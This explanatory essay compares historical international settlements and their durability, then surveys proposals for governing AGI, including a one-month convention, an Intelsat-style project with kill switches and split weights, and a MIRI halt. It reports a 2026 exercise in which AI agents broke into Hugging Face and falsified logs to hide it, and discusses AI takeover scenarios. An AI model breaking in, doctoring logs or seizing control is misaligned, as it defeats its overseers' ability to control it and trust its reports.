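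In May 1997 NATO and Russia signed a Founding Act that set up a joint council. Yeltsin had tried to include a Russian veto over any later expansion into former Soviet republics, and Clinton had refused. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including the three Baltic states. At Bucharest in 2008 NATO's leaders declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members one day, but France and Germany blocked the start of a formal process. That August Russia fought a short war with Georgia. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

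President Vladimir Putin has used the supposed promise of 1990 to justify these actions, as recently as December 2025. Just Security calls the claim a canard and adds that Yeltsin never raised it with his American counterpart. The second statement is hard to reconcile with Yeltsin's 1993 letter, which invoked the "spirit" of the treaty, unless it refers only to a spoken promise, which Yeltsin did not claim.

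Smith (2026), a thesis on how NATO came to expand, treats both the fall of the Wall and German unification as critical junctures on the way to enlargement. They clearly were for Germany, but the case is weaker for NATO's membership, because the settlement of 1990 left enlargement possible but did not make it likely. It kept NATO in existence and did not limit its membership. The Clinton administration and its allies chose enlargement a few years later, and they could have gone slower or stopped after the first three countries. The half-promise to Ukraine and Georgia, 18 years after German unification, was an even freer choice.

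Russia's wars are even less directly connected to the settlement. *NATO Enlargement*, an article in *International Politics*, argues that relations with Russia would probably have soured anyway as Russia reacted to its declining influence, and that enlargement worsened them but was not the main cause. It points out that new members made NATO weaker and that Russia did not respond militarily to any perceived threat from Europe until after it took Crimea. Shifrinson's findings suggest otherwise, since a government given false assurances has some reason to feel insecure.

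In *Correspondence* (Maass and Shifrinson 2017), Maass accepts much of Shifrinson's evidence about what American officials offered in 1990, but he objects to conflating that question with whether the offer explains Russia's later conduct and whether anyone acted wrongly. He is right to separate them. Even if every informal assurance about Poland was sincere and the West broke it, this would not explain why Russia attacked Ukraine, which was outside NATO and whose borders Russia had promised in writing to respect.

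### Whether 1991 confirmed the order of 1945

Ikenberry reads the end of the Cold War as confirmation of his theory. The institutions created from 1945 onward survived the loss of the enemy that had helped hold them together, and countries that had been outside them asked to join. They also made the end of the Cold War easier to accept. In his question to Gorbachev in February 1990, Baker was in effect arguing for institutional restraint. He suggested that a powerful Germany would be safer for the Soviet Union inside an alliance with American troops than on its own. Gorbachev eventually accepted a version of this argument, although German money and the lack of any realistic alternative must have helped.

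The obvious objection is that Russia never got a settled place in this order. It kept its permanent seat at the UN, joined the IMF in 1992 and attended the G7's meetings as a full member from the late 1990s until the others expelled it over Crimea. In European security, though, it was only a partner, which could speak in NATO's councils but not vote. Sarotte concludes that her evidence challenges the view that the United States tried to integrate its former enemy after the Cold War. War on the Rocks' *Promises Made, Promises Broken* (2016) similarly criticizes Western governments for leaving a zone of insecurity between NATO and Russia, but also holds Russia partly responsible.

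Spohr replies that the West did offer Russia partnership and that the greater failure was Yeltsin's inability to build a stable democracy and a working market economy. Both could be true. Ikenberry's bargain depends on members whose decisions outsiders can observe and trust, and Russia's decisions were becoming harder to observe and trust while NATO was deciding whom to admit. An organisation that gave Russia a real say would have needed something like the UN veto. That might have kept Russia inside, as the veto has at the UN, but it would also have let Russia block any joint defence of Poland or Estonia. Those countries had asked for NATO membership because they did not want to depend on Russian consent.

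## What made some designs last and others fail

Some designs from the five episodes are still in force, while others collapsed within a generation or never began. The answers to the six questions about each case show how similar the circumstances were.

| Question | Paris, 1919 | Bretton Woods, 1944 | San Francisco, 1945 | Atomic talks, 1946 | End of the Cold War, 1989–91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
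| Who held power? | The US led in wealth but needed Britain and France | The US was the main creditor | The US, with the Soviet Union and Britain | Only the US had the bomb | The US and West Germany, but the Soviet Union had to consent |
| How exhausted were the parties? | The European victors were worn out | Britain depended on American money | Europe was in ruins | The Soviet Union was badly damaged but building a bomb | The Soviet economy was failing |
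| What set the deadline? | Armies going home | The end of the war | The end of the war | The first Soviet bomb, at an unknown date | East German emigration and fear for Gorbachev's position |
| What had anyone planned? | Several drafts for the League, little on procedure | Two and a half years of Anglo-American work | More than three years of official drafting | Seven weeks of consultants' work | Little, so governments extended existing bodies |
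| Who had no part? | Germany, Russia, most colonies | Enemy states, most colonies | Enemy states, neutrals, most colonies | Most of the UN's members | Most of Germany's wartime enemies |
| How could later governments change it? | Every Council member had a veto | Large majorities, with an American veto | Two-thirds of members, including all five permanent ones | No agreement to change | No amendment procedure in the treaty on Germany |

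Preparation does not explain which designs lasted. The League was among the best-prepared parts of the Paris settlement, and the International Trade Organization followed years of negotiation, yet both failed. Strict amendment rules do not explain it either, since every design that came into force was hard to amend. Excluding small states and colonies was unjust but seldom made a design fail. Excluding a great power, as happened to Germany and Russia in 1919, may have mattered more.

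The clearest difference is that the designs that failed required strong states to act against their own interests. League members were supposed to cut off trade with an aggressor even if they wanted its help against someone else, and the United States was supposed to exchange dollars for gold even when it was running short. Both commitments failed. The UN veto, the IMF's lending and the ILO's labour conventions survive, and they rarely require a great power to act against its interests. Five cases can only suggest such a pattern.

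### Temporal leverage

Each ratio below is the time a choice's effects lasted, measured from the end of its window, divided by the length of that window. For effects still in force, the time runs to October 2026.

| Choice | Window | Duration of effects | Temporal leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 18 January 1919 to January 1920, about a year | To April 1946, 26 years | 26 |
| Bretton Woods exchange-rate pegs | 1 to 22 July 1944, 22 days | To August 1971, 27 years | About 450 |
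| International Monetary Fund | 1 to 22 July 1944, 22 days | 82 years so far | About 1,360 |
| UN Charter | 25 April to 26 June 1945, 63 days | 81 years so far | About 470 |
| International control of atomic energy | 24 January to 30 December 1946, about 11 months | None | 0 |
| Treaty on Germany | 9 November 1989 to 3 October 1990, 329 days | 36 years so far | 40 |

The UN Charter has already lasted three times as long as the Bretton Woods currency pegs, but the two have nearly the same score because the San Francisco conference, which drafted the Charter, also took three times as long as the one at Bretton Woods.

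The ratio also depends heavily on when the window is taken to open. If the Fund's window began with White's first outline in December 1941, its leverage falls to about 30. If the Charter's began with the State Department's serious work in early 1942, its leverage is about 24. Both figures are lower than the one for the treaty on Germany. If the League's window was only the eleven days in which the commission drafted the Covenant, its leverage rises to nearly 900.

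The ratio shows that people can decide something quickly and live with it for a long time, but it can't show that the design was the reason. The UN Charter has lasted through eighty years in which nuclear weapons discouraged war between the great powers, and a worse charter might have lasted just as long. To separate the effect of design from the effect of circumstances, researchers need to study many organisations, including plenty that failed.

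### How international organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed. She counted only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, and left out those that other international organisations had created.

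The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had ended within two decades. These figures leave out the organisations that still exist, so they don't give the life expectancy of a new one. The dead also include 61 organisations that were replaced by a successor, as the League was by the United Nations. Governments dissolved another 58, merged 40 into other bodies, and let 48 lapse through inactivity.

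The upheavals that let governments create new institutions also destroyed many old ones. In the 1930s, 25 per cent of existing organisations ended, and in the 1940s, 29 per cent. The figure was only 5 per cent in the 1980s but rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a feature raises or lowers the risk that an organisation will end once it has survived to a given age. European regional bodies had about seven times the risk of global ones. If a body with a successor counts as surviving, security organisations had about 1.8 times the risk of economic ones, while technical and scientific bodies had about half. Of the 19 technical bodies that existed in 1914, only two ended because of the First World War. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, outlived both world wars, probably because governments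 on every side still wanted to send letters.

Each additional member was associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of an organisation ending. Larger memberships may be partly a result of survival, as she acknowledges, because successful organisations attract members and she counted members at the end of each organisation's life, or in 2015 for the survivors. The association alone therefore does not show that founders should recruit more members.

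### Which designs survive

In a narrower study, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) tested the founding rules themselves. They sampled 150 organisations from a list of 534, balancing the sample by region and subject and adding some prominent ones, such as the UN and the IMF, that the draw had missed. By the end of 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had shut down, 16 had been replaced by new bodies and 9 had been absorbed into existing ones. The estimated median lifetime was about 65 years.

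The strongest predictor of survival was a secretariat with more than 50 staff. In the main models for the years since 1945, organisations of that size had roughly a ninth of the risk of ending that smaller ones had. In the model that goes back to 1815, they had about a quarter of the risk. Only four large organisations in the sample ended outright: the League, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council and an intergovernmental bureau for computing.

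Staff can help an organisation survive by brokering compromises between members, finding new work when the old work disappears, or looking for other donors when a large one stops paying. Debre and Dijkstra's examples include the IMF, whose staff helped give it a new role after the financial crisis of 2008.

The staffing result may be overstated. Governments hire more people for organisations they already mean to keep, so a large staff may be a sign of support and not its cause. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility without taking a side. Exact staff numbers were also available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. When the researchers found no sign of a sizeable staff in histories of an organisation, they classed it as small. Obscure organisations that failed long ago were therefore more likely to be classed as small, which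 would exaggerate the link between staff size and survival.

Clauses on amendment and withdrawal made no detectable difference to survival. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that a good amendment rule keeps an institution alive, because the test recorded only whether the founding treaty had an amendment procedure or an expiry date. The Covenant and the Charter both had amendment procedures, so the test could not show whether an easier one would have helped either of them.

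Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first ten years or so than those that required consensus, and less likely afterwards. Twelve of the 60 with majority voting died, at an average age of 15. Perhaps a government that loses early votes leaves before it has invested much, though the study doesn't establish this.

Survival can also be a low standard for success. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that had promised free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and nearly 38 per cent as "zombies", which kept meeting but made little progress towards their goals.

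She identified the zombies with a gravity model, a standard formula that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a common language. If an organisation was still active but its members traded less than the formula predicted, she counted it as a zombie for that year. The measure is rough because poor roads or a civil war can reduce trade however well the secretariat works. It also misses changes of purpose, as with the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little on trade but became important in peacekeeping after 1990.

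Gray argues that an organisation needs capable staff and enough independence to use them. She describes the Caribbean trade body CARICOM, whose founders put the secretariat in Georgetown to honour Guyana's leader. Guyana was fairly prosperous then, but as it grew poorer and the city more dangerous, the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts, an unintended problem that no voting rule would have prevented.

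By Gray's standard, the UN's Military Staff Committee is a zombie, and so was the IMF before it became a powerful lender. Her 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University compares an organisation's activity with its own past and uses four categories instead of three: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Change needs its own category because an organisation's role can shift, as the IMF's did.

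### Peace terms and outside pressure

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires made under pressure from third parties were significantly more likely to fail, while those that followed consistently one-sided fighting lasted longer. They argue that a lasting peace has terms close to what each side could expect from more fighting. If one side thinks it could do better by returning to war, monitors and penalties may not hold it back.

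A later study suggests that the kind of outside pressure matters. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2019) compares similar wars with and without such pressure, using ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Ceasefires tended to break down sooner under diplomatic pressure and last longer under military pressure, while economic pressure had no long-run effect. Pechenkina argues that weak pressure leaves a dissatisfied party free to fight again, whereas severe pressure makes the likely losses from another war too great.

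These findings concern ceasefires, not whole international orders, but they fit the contrast between the Treaty of Sèvres, which the Allies imposed, and the longer-lived Treaty of Lausanne, which reflected Kemal's victories. The Versailles terms did reflect Germany's weakness in 1919, but by the mid-1930s Germany was no longer weak. A settlement can therefore match the balance of power at signing and still fail when that balance changes.

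### Power or rules

The main realist objection is that states create institutions to serve their own interests, and the strongest states decide how much any rule matters. John Mearsheimer is the best-known advocate of this view, and Schweller's doubts about Ikenberry's theory support it. If realists are right, the order of 1945 lasted because American power lasted, and the way it was drafted mattered little.

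The decline of American power was one test of the institutions of 1945. In that year the United States produced 60 per cent of the industrial world's output, according to the historian Daniel Sargent in Engelsberg Ideas' *World order*. He puts its share of the whole world economy at about half in 1950 and about a quarter by 1980. On a simple realist view, the institutions should have changed as American power declined.

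The Bretton Woods currency pegs ended when they became a burden on Washington, much as Mearsheimer would expect. Other arrangements barely changed as power shifted. Britain and France kept their Security Council vetoes after losing their empires, and Sargent (2025), in *Remaking the World Order Requires Thinking Outside the Box*, describes the Council as "affirmative action for erstwhile colonial powers". China and Japan have similar voting shares in the IMF, though China's economy is several times larger. These arrangements persist because the amendment rules give their beneficiaries a veto, and power alone would not have preserved them.

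Realists can reply that institutions follow power after a delay because they are hard to renegotiate. That is a reasonable explanation for a lag of ten or twenty years. But if a rule can stay out of line with the balance of power for eighty years, it is having an effect of its own, and realists who explain so long a lag this way have conceded most of the argument.

Debre and Dijkstra also tested two realist variables, war between members and the distribution of military and economic strength. Neither predicted death or replacement. But the sample included only 36 deaths, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the result is weaker evidence against realism than they suggest.

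Ikenberry's *Reflections on After victory* (2019) revisits these debates and considers how his argument holds up after the Iraq War, the rise of China and the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. Iraq is a hard case for his theory because in 2003 the United States sought the Security Council's approval for an invasion, failed to get it, and invaded anyway. The theory can account for this if restraint means making it harder to act alone. France and Germany refused to take part, and the United States had fewer partners than in the Gulf War of 1991. This was a real constraint, but a much weaker one than a constitution places on a government at home.

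The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because neither power nor rules alone can explain the whole record. The United States used its power to decide which rules came into force and which ones it would obey when they went against its interests. The rules then preserved the positions of some states after their power had declined.

### Designed in 1945 or improvised from 1947

Sargent disputes the usual story on different grounds, arguing that nobody designed the order people remember. He compares it to a cathedral that generations of builders kept altering. The planners of 1944 and 1945 wanted institutions for the whole world, including the Soviet Union. The order that lasted, he argues, was an American-led one in part of a divided world, which Truman's government put together from 1947 onward in response to particular emergencies.

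Congress's behaviour in 1945 supports him. Within weeks of Japan's surrender, the United States ended its wartime aid to its allies. Keynes came to Washington for a loan and got $3.75 billion at 2 per cent, on condition that Britain dismantle its imperial trade preferences. The United States showed little sign yet of preparing to pay for Europe's recovery or to station troops there permanently.

The Cold War changed this. In March 1947 Truman asked Congress for $400 million to help Greece and Turkey resist communist pressure, and promised to support other threatened countries, a policy known as the Truman Doctrine. That June his secretary of state, George Marshall, proposed a recovery programme for Europe. From 1948 the Marshall Plan provided about $13 billion, mostly as grants. The recipients set up an organisation in Paris to coordinate the aid, and in 1961 its members turned it into the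 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which still exists.

Twelve governments signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington on 4 April 1949, creating NATO. Under Article 5, members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, but each takes only "such action as it deems necessary". The US Senate, which had objected to Article 10 of the League Covenant, approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13. The looser wording and fear of the Soviet Union both helped it pass.

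Sargent is right that this alliance, with its aid and its nuclear guarantee, did more for western Europe's security than the Charter did. But NATO's founding did not guarantee its survival. In his essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Sargent argues that the Republicans might have taken the United States out of NATO if Dwight Eisenhower had not won control of the party in 1952. He also notes that Congress came close to cutting off money for American troops in Europe in the late 1960s.

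But he overstates the contrast between design and improvisation. The improvisers built on the designers' work. NATO's legal basis was the right of collective self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, and the stopgap trade agreement of 1947 grew out of plans for the International Trade Organization. NATO was itself a design, drafted quickly by a few officials. The formal talks began in July 1948 and took nine months, which gives the treaty a temporal leverage of about 100 so far. The history of the late 1940s looks more like a series of short windows than one window in 1945 followed by decades of drift.

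The American commitment to the 1945 settlement depended on a threat that the planners had hoped to avoid, which is the larger problem for the settlement's admirers. Without the Cold War, the IMF and the UN would probably still have existed, but with much less American money and protection. The threat cannot fully explain why the settlement lasted, though, because NATO outlived the Soviet Union and then doubled its membership.

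### The designs that people forget

Any list of famous settlements favours the ones that survived. Including the League and the atomic talks corrects for this a little, but only adds failures that are themselves famous. Few people study the thousands of proposals that never reached a conference, or the successful institutions that eventually disappeared.

The Treaty of Paris created the European Commission of the Danube in 1856, after the Crimean War, to keep the lower river open to shipping. The commission had its own ships, police and courts, and collected its own dues. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recounts, it survived several European wars and adapted to a new membership after 1918, but it ended in 1939. Someone assessing it in 1930 would have called it a textbook case of durable design. The peace congress took about five weeks to reach a treaty, so the commission's temporal leverage (its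 lifespan divided by the negotiating time) was more than 800, well above the UN Charter's so far.

*The Death of Major International Organizations* counts 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, although they die far less often than minor ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, finds that outside shocks are a leading cause. It is therefore risky to assume that the features of surviving organisations explain their survival, because some may not yet have faced a shock that would end them.

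The League of Nations is the clearest example of a settlement that failed despite features that the statistical studies or the other cases would associate with a longer life. It had a large secretariat, dozens of members and a carefully prepared text. It lacked the lasting membership of every great power, which the veto helped the UN to secure.

### Japan's constitution

Japan's constitution is the most extreme example of a quick choice with long effects. In early 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the American occupation, was dissatisfied with the Japanese government's cautious proposals for constitutional reform and gave the job to his own staff. About two dozen Americans began work on 4 February and had a complete draft by 12 February. Several were lawyers, but none specialized in constitutional law, and Beate Sirota, who drafted the clauses on women's rights, was 22.

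MacArthur wanted the new constitution settled before an Allied commission with authority over constitutional changes was due to start meeting at the end of February. His staff handed their draft to surprised Japanese ministers on 13 February. Japanese officials and legislators then made changes, including adding a second elected chamber, but kept most of the structure. The constitution took effect on 3 May 1947. In Article 9, Japan renounces war and promises not to maintain armed forces.

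Nobody had amended Japan's postwar constitution by May 2025, 78 years after it took effect. If the window was the nine days of drafting, the constitution's temporal leverage, meaning the time it has lasted divided by the length of the window, is more than 3,000. Including the months of Japanese debate would make the figure much lower, but still high.

Japan's constitution has lasted partly because it is hard to amend. A change needs two-thirds of all the members of both houses and then a majority in a referendum. This rule blocked revision for decades after Japan regained its independence in 1952, although the party that has governed for most of the time since 1955 has always wanted to revise the constitution. After the 2016 elections, parties that favoured some kind of revision had two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but they could not agree on a text, and by then many voters had become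 attached to Article 9.

Japanese governments also found ways around the text. They created the Self-Defence Forces in 1954, arguing that a country may keep the minimum force it needs to protect itself. In 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 again to let those forces help an ally under attack in some circumstances. Japan now has one of the world's stronger militaries, although its constitution appears to forbid having one. As with the UN's experience of abstentions and peacekeeping, a text that nobody can amend may last partly because officials stop reading it literally.

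### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Both withdrawals took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration announced that the country would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, about half of them connected to the UN, including the convention that underlies the UN's climate negotiations.

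Leaving the WHO was legally simple for the United States. When it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed. The WHO said the United States still owed dues when the notice period ended, but it had no way to collect them. The WHO's strongest member had always stayed mainly because its government believed membership was worthwhile.

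The organisations may well survive. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die as a larger share of members leaves, but that the departure of a region's dominant state is associated with survival. Many such states come back, often after reforms. The United States left the ILO in 1977 and returned in 1980, and it has already left UNESCO twice and rejoined twice. However, the evidence ends around 2014 and mostly concerns single departures, so it may not apply when the leading state leaves dozens of bodies at once and other donors are also cutting their budgets.

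The United States has mostly left bodies where it had one vote among many. It still has its permanent seat on the Security Council, its veto over amendments to the IMF's articles, and its membership of NATO. This fits both the realist view that a great power values institutions it can control and the UN founders' belief that a veto would keep the great powers in the organization.

A government can also weaken an institution without leaving it. The World Trade Organization's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges, which requires consensus. In 2025 Trump imposed high tariffs on most of the organisation's members without withdrawing the United States from it. Something similar could happen to NATO. Sargent quotes the US defence secretary as saying in February 2025 that the United States was no longer "the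 primary guarantor of security in Europe". A law of December 2023 bars the president from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it doesn't oblige him to send troops if a member is attacked.

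## Proposals for an international settlement around AGI

No government has yet proposed a full settlement for the arrival of AGI. A few researchers have drafted one, partly so that a text is ready if politicians suddenly want one. The drafts set out who would control AGI, who would benefit from it and what limits would apply. The researchers disagree most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some want governments to manage its arrival together, while others want them to prevent it until someone knows how to make it safe.

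### A one-month convention

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants the United States to promise that it will stop developing the most advanced AI for one month when an intelligence explosion begins. The government would spend the month negotiating treaties with other countries. He calls the plan a work in progress and doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research.

Under MacAskill's plan, a panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data as guidelines. He wants the threshold to come before AI could take over and before one country is so far ahead that nobody can threaten it. The threats he has in mind include stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), withholding essential equipment and even nuclear retaliation. But he wants the threshold to come late enough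 that politicians can see what is coming and negotiators can get useful help from AI.

He does not explain who would choose the experts. Their ruling would halt work at some of the world's most valuable companies, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to influence it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the plan also appeared, pointed out that the panel might declare an explosion too early. Governments might also wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

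Under MacAskill's proposal, other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier work and did not try to steal model weights. He is thinking mainly of China and some European countries. Their delegates could give input, but he expects the United States to make the final decisions because he doubts it would accept anything else. He compares this with the founding of the UN, when countries earned membership partly by joining the war against the Axis. He also says the United States wrote almost the whole Charter, though this overstates the American share. He thinks the UN came close to succeeding but fell short.

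The delegates would draft treaties on AI itself, covering limits on its development, spending on safety, and whether many people or only a few should have superintelligence. Other treaties would cover new weapons of mass destruction and newly valuable resources, such as solar power in space and deuterium from the oceans for fusion fuel. The delegates would also have to decide how to protect democracy and people's incomes once machines can replace soldiers, police and workers, and what rights to give AI systems that might be sentient.

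This is a lot for one month, given that the San Francisco conference took two months to finish a single treaty that officials had been drafting for more than three years. MacAskill expects governments and think tanks to do much of the work beforehand, as the drafters of national constitutions often do, and says the delegates could extend the convention if they needed more time. He doesn't discuss how the treaties would get through the US Senate.

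One objection is that the United States might prefer to race ahead and take all the power for itself. MacAskill replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. He also expects political leaders to be nervous about an upheaval in which they could lose their positions. The United States would give up little by pausing if its lead were much longer than a month, as he expects, but he concedes that the plan might fail if the lead were only a few months.

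MacAskill responds to the complaint that the League and the UN were too weak by arguing that narrower treaties have worked better. His examples are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that created the WTO. Two of these look less impressive now, since the WTO's appeals court cannot hear cases and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's last three review conferences failed. His plan also depends on an intelligence explosion that takes months or a few years. One that took days or weeks, which he considers very unlikely, could be nearly over before the delegates arrived.

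MacAskill has more trouble with the objection that the treaties would not bind the United States for long. The country would resume AI development after the one-month meeting, and might soon be powerful enough to ignore whatever it had signed. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, but this is only a hope. He adds that the treaties could require all further AI development to go through an international project. That would give them some force, but such a project would be a much bigger undertaking than a one-month meeting.

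The alternative he takes most seriously is to regulate these matters as soon as possible instead of planning a convention. He prefers to wait because negotiators will later know more, have better AI to help them, and find more politicians willing to listen. He also thinks a planned convention would encourage earlier regulation.

### Whether the first AGI project could become a world government

MacAskill's interest in an international project comes partly from an argument he and Rose Hadshar make in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government. They treat this as one possibility among several, and each step of the argument is open to doubt.

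Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow. Hadshar and MacAskill think the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and any later systems the AGI built. They assume that developers can make an AI reliably do what they want, which developers cannot yet do. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If developers have not solved this problem when AGI arrives, the board may have little control over it.

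The next step is that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence and gives the project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Hadshar and MacAskill say this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. They argue that nobody can rule out an intelligence explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. This is a good reason to plan for one, but it gives little indication of how likely one is.

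The length of the leader's head start also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American project might therefore have only about six months to gain an overwhelming advantage, unless its own AI widened the gap.

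Hadshar and MacAskill then suggest that a project with superintelligence might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very rapidly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. They call this speculative. Factories and power stations take time to build even with excellent designs, and other governments would probably notice them. Those governments could threaten war, or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, unless they got access to the model. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not make the Soviet Union accept American terms, although superintelligence, unlike the bomb, could design its own improvements.

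A project that had won such an advantage would be free to keep it or give it up, for instance by publishing its model. Hadshar and MacAskill think a private company would be the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. A state-run project would have no government above it to do this. But it would probably remain part of the state that created it, so the result would be closer to one country dominating the others than to a new world government.

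The argument therefore supports a possibility worth preparing for. Hadshar and MacAskill's policy conclusions are tentative. They think the possibility makes it more desirable for several democratic governments to run the first AGI project together under temporary rules. They want each member to have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country might create millions of digital citizens and use their votes to take control.

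They defend leaving out non-democracies partly with arithmetic. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only one. If the second step also started from 100 million, it would be a factor of 80, or nearly two orders. More importantly, a scale on which including most of humanity counts as a small gain seems a poor guide to who should have a vote. They argue more convincingly on practical grounds that the United States would probably refuse to share power with every country.

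### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the project in detail and includes a draft treaty. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. It began under temporary rules that its members later renegotiated.

MacAskill's project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan also makes essential chips, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people.

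| Who holds the equity | Share | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent | Yes |
| The eight other founding members | 15 per cent | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 per cent, sold in stages | Countries only |

Members would vote in proportion to their equity. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include what values to give the AI, when to release it and how to amend the treaty. MacAskill's main proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine), but his draft treaty omits this condition.

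The omission could let the United States amend the rules by itself. If companies, which have no votes, bought all the equity on sale, at most 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The American 52 per cent would then make up at least 67.5 per cent of the voting equity, just over two-thirds. That would be enough to amend the rules under the draft treaty, unless the treaty also capped the American vote at 52 per cent, as MacAskill seems to intend. With the extra condition, the United States would also need the support of five other founders. In either case, it could block any amendment.

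MacAskill also wants physical safeguards, because the United States might seize the project once the project had built AGI. Half the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide the pieces among the founders, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders consented. These measures would probably make a seizure harder, but not impossible. A government that controlled a data centre could look for its kill switch, and the weights have to be decrypted somewhere for the model to run.

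Members would need approval for any training run outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps developers count to measure the size of a run. Non-members that respected the limit would get a share of the profits, some access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that broke the limit.

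The project would speed up AI development, since MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He would accept an earlier AGI in return for developers being far enough ahead to slow down or stop at dangerous moments. The plan works only if the project slows down when it should, but the government controlling most of its decisions would also want to stay ahead.

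The allies would have to persuade the United States to join. MacAskill suggests they form a coalition first and then offer money, skilled staff and secure supplies of chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, or to sell it to China. He accepts that such threats seem unlikely today but thinks they would become more credible if governments believed an intelligence explosion was near. However, he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as another invention on the scale of electricity, which would make it harder to win support for the whole project.

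The treaty would be temporary. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A deadline for talks does not guarantee agreement, as the UN's founders found with their review conference. If members could not agree in time, the United States would presumably still have its 52 per cent, along with whatever extra power AGI had given it.

### A halt until someone can make superintelligence safe

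Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject a joint project because they think nobody, including an international body, would know how to make a superintelligence share human values. Their draft agreement would stop governments and companies from building a superintelligence, possibly for decades.

In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would lead as the first members of an executive council, which could add other powerful states. China would therefore start with a say equal to that of the United States, whereas in MacAskill's project it could only buy a minority share. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, either for security and access to AI for permitted uses or under pressure from sanctions. But they want only a few governments to have to approve changes, so that the rules can be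 updated as the technology changes.

The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban's threshold is a thousandth of the size at which MacAskill's project would require approval. Some models that existed in 2025 exceed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using such models under the agreement.

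Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing, so limits on computing would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without needing permission. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, but it would still allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

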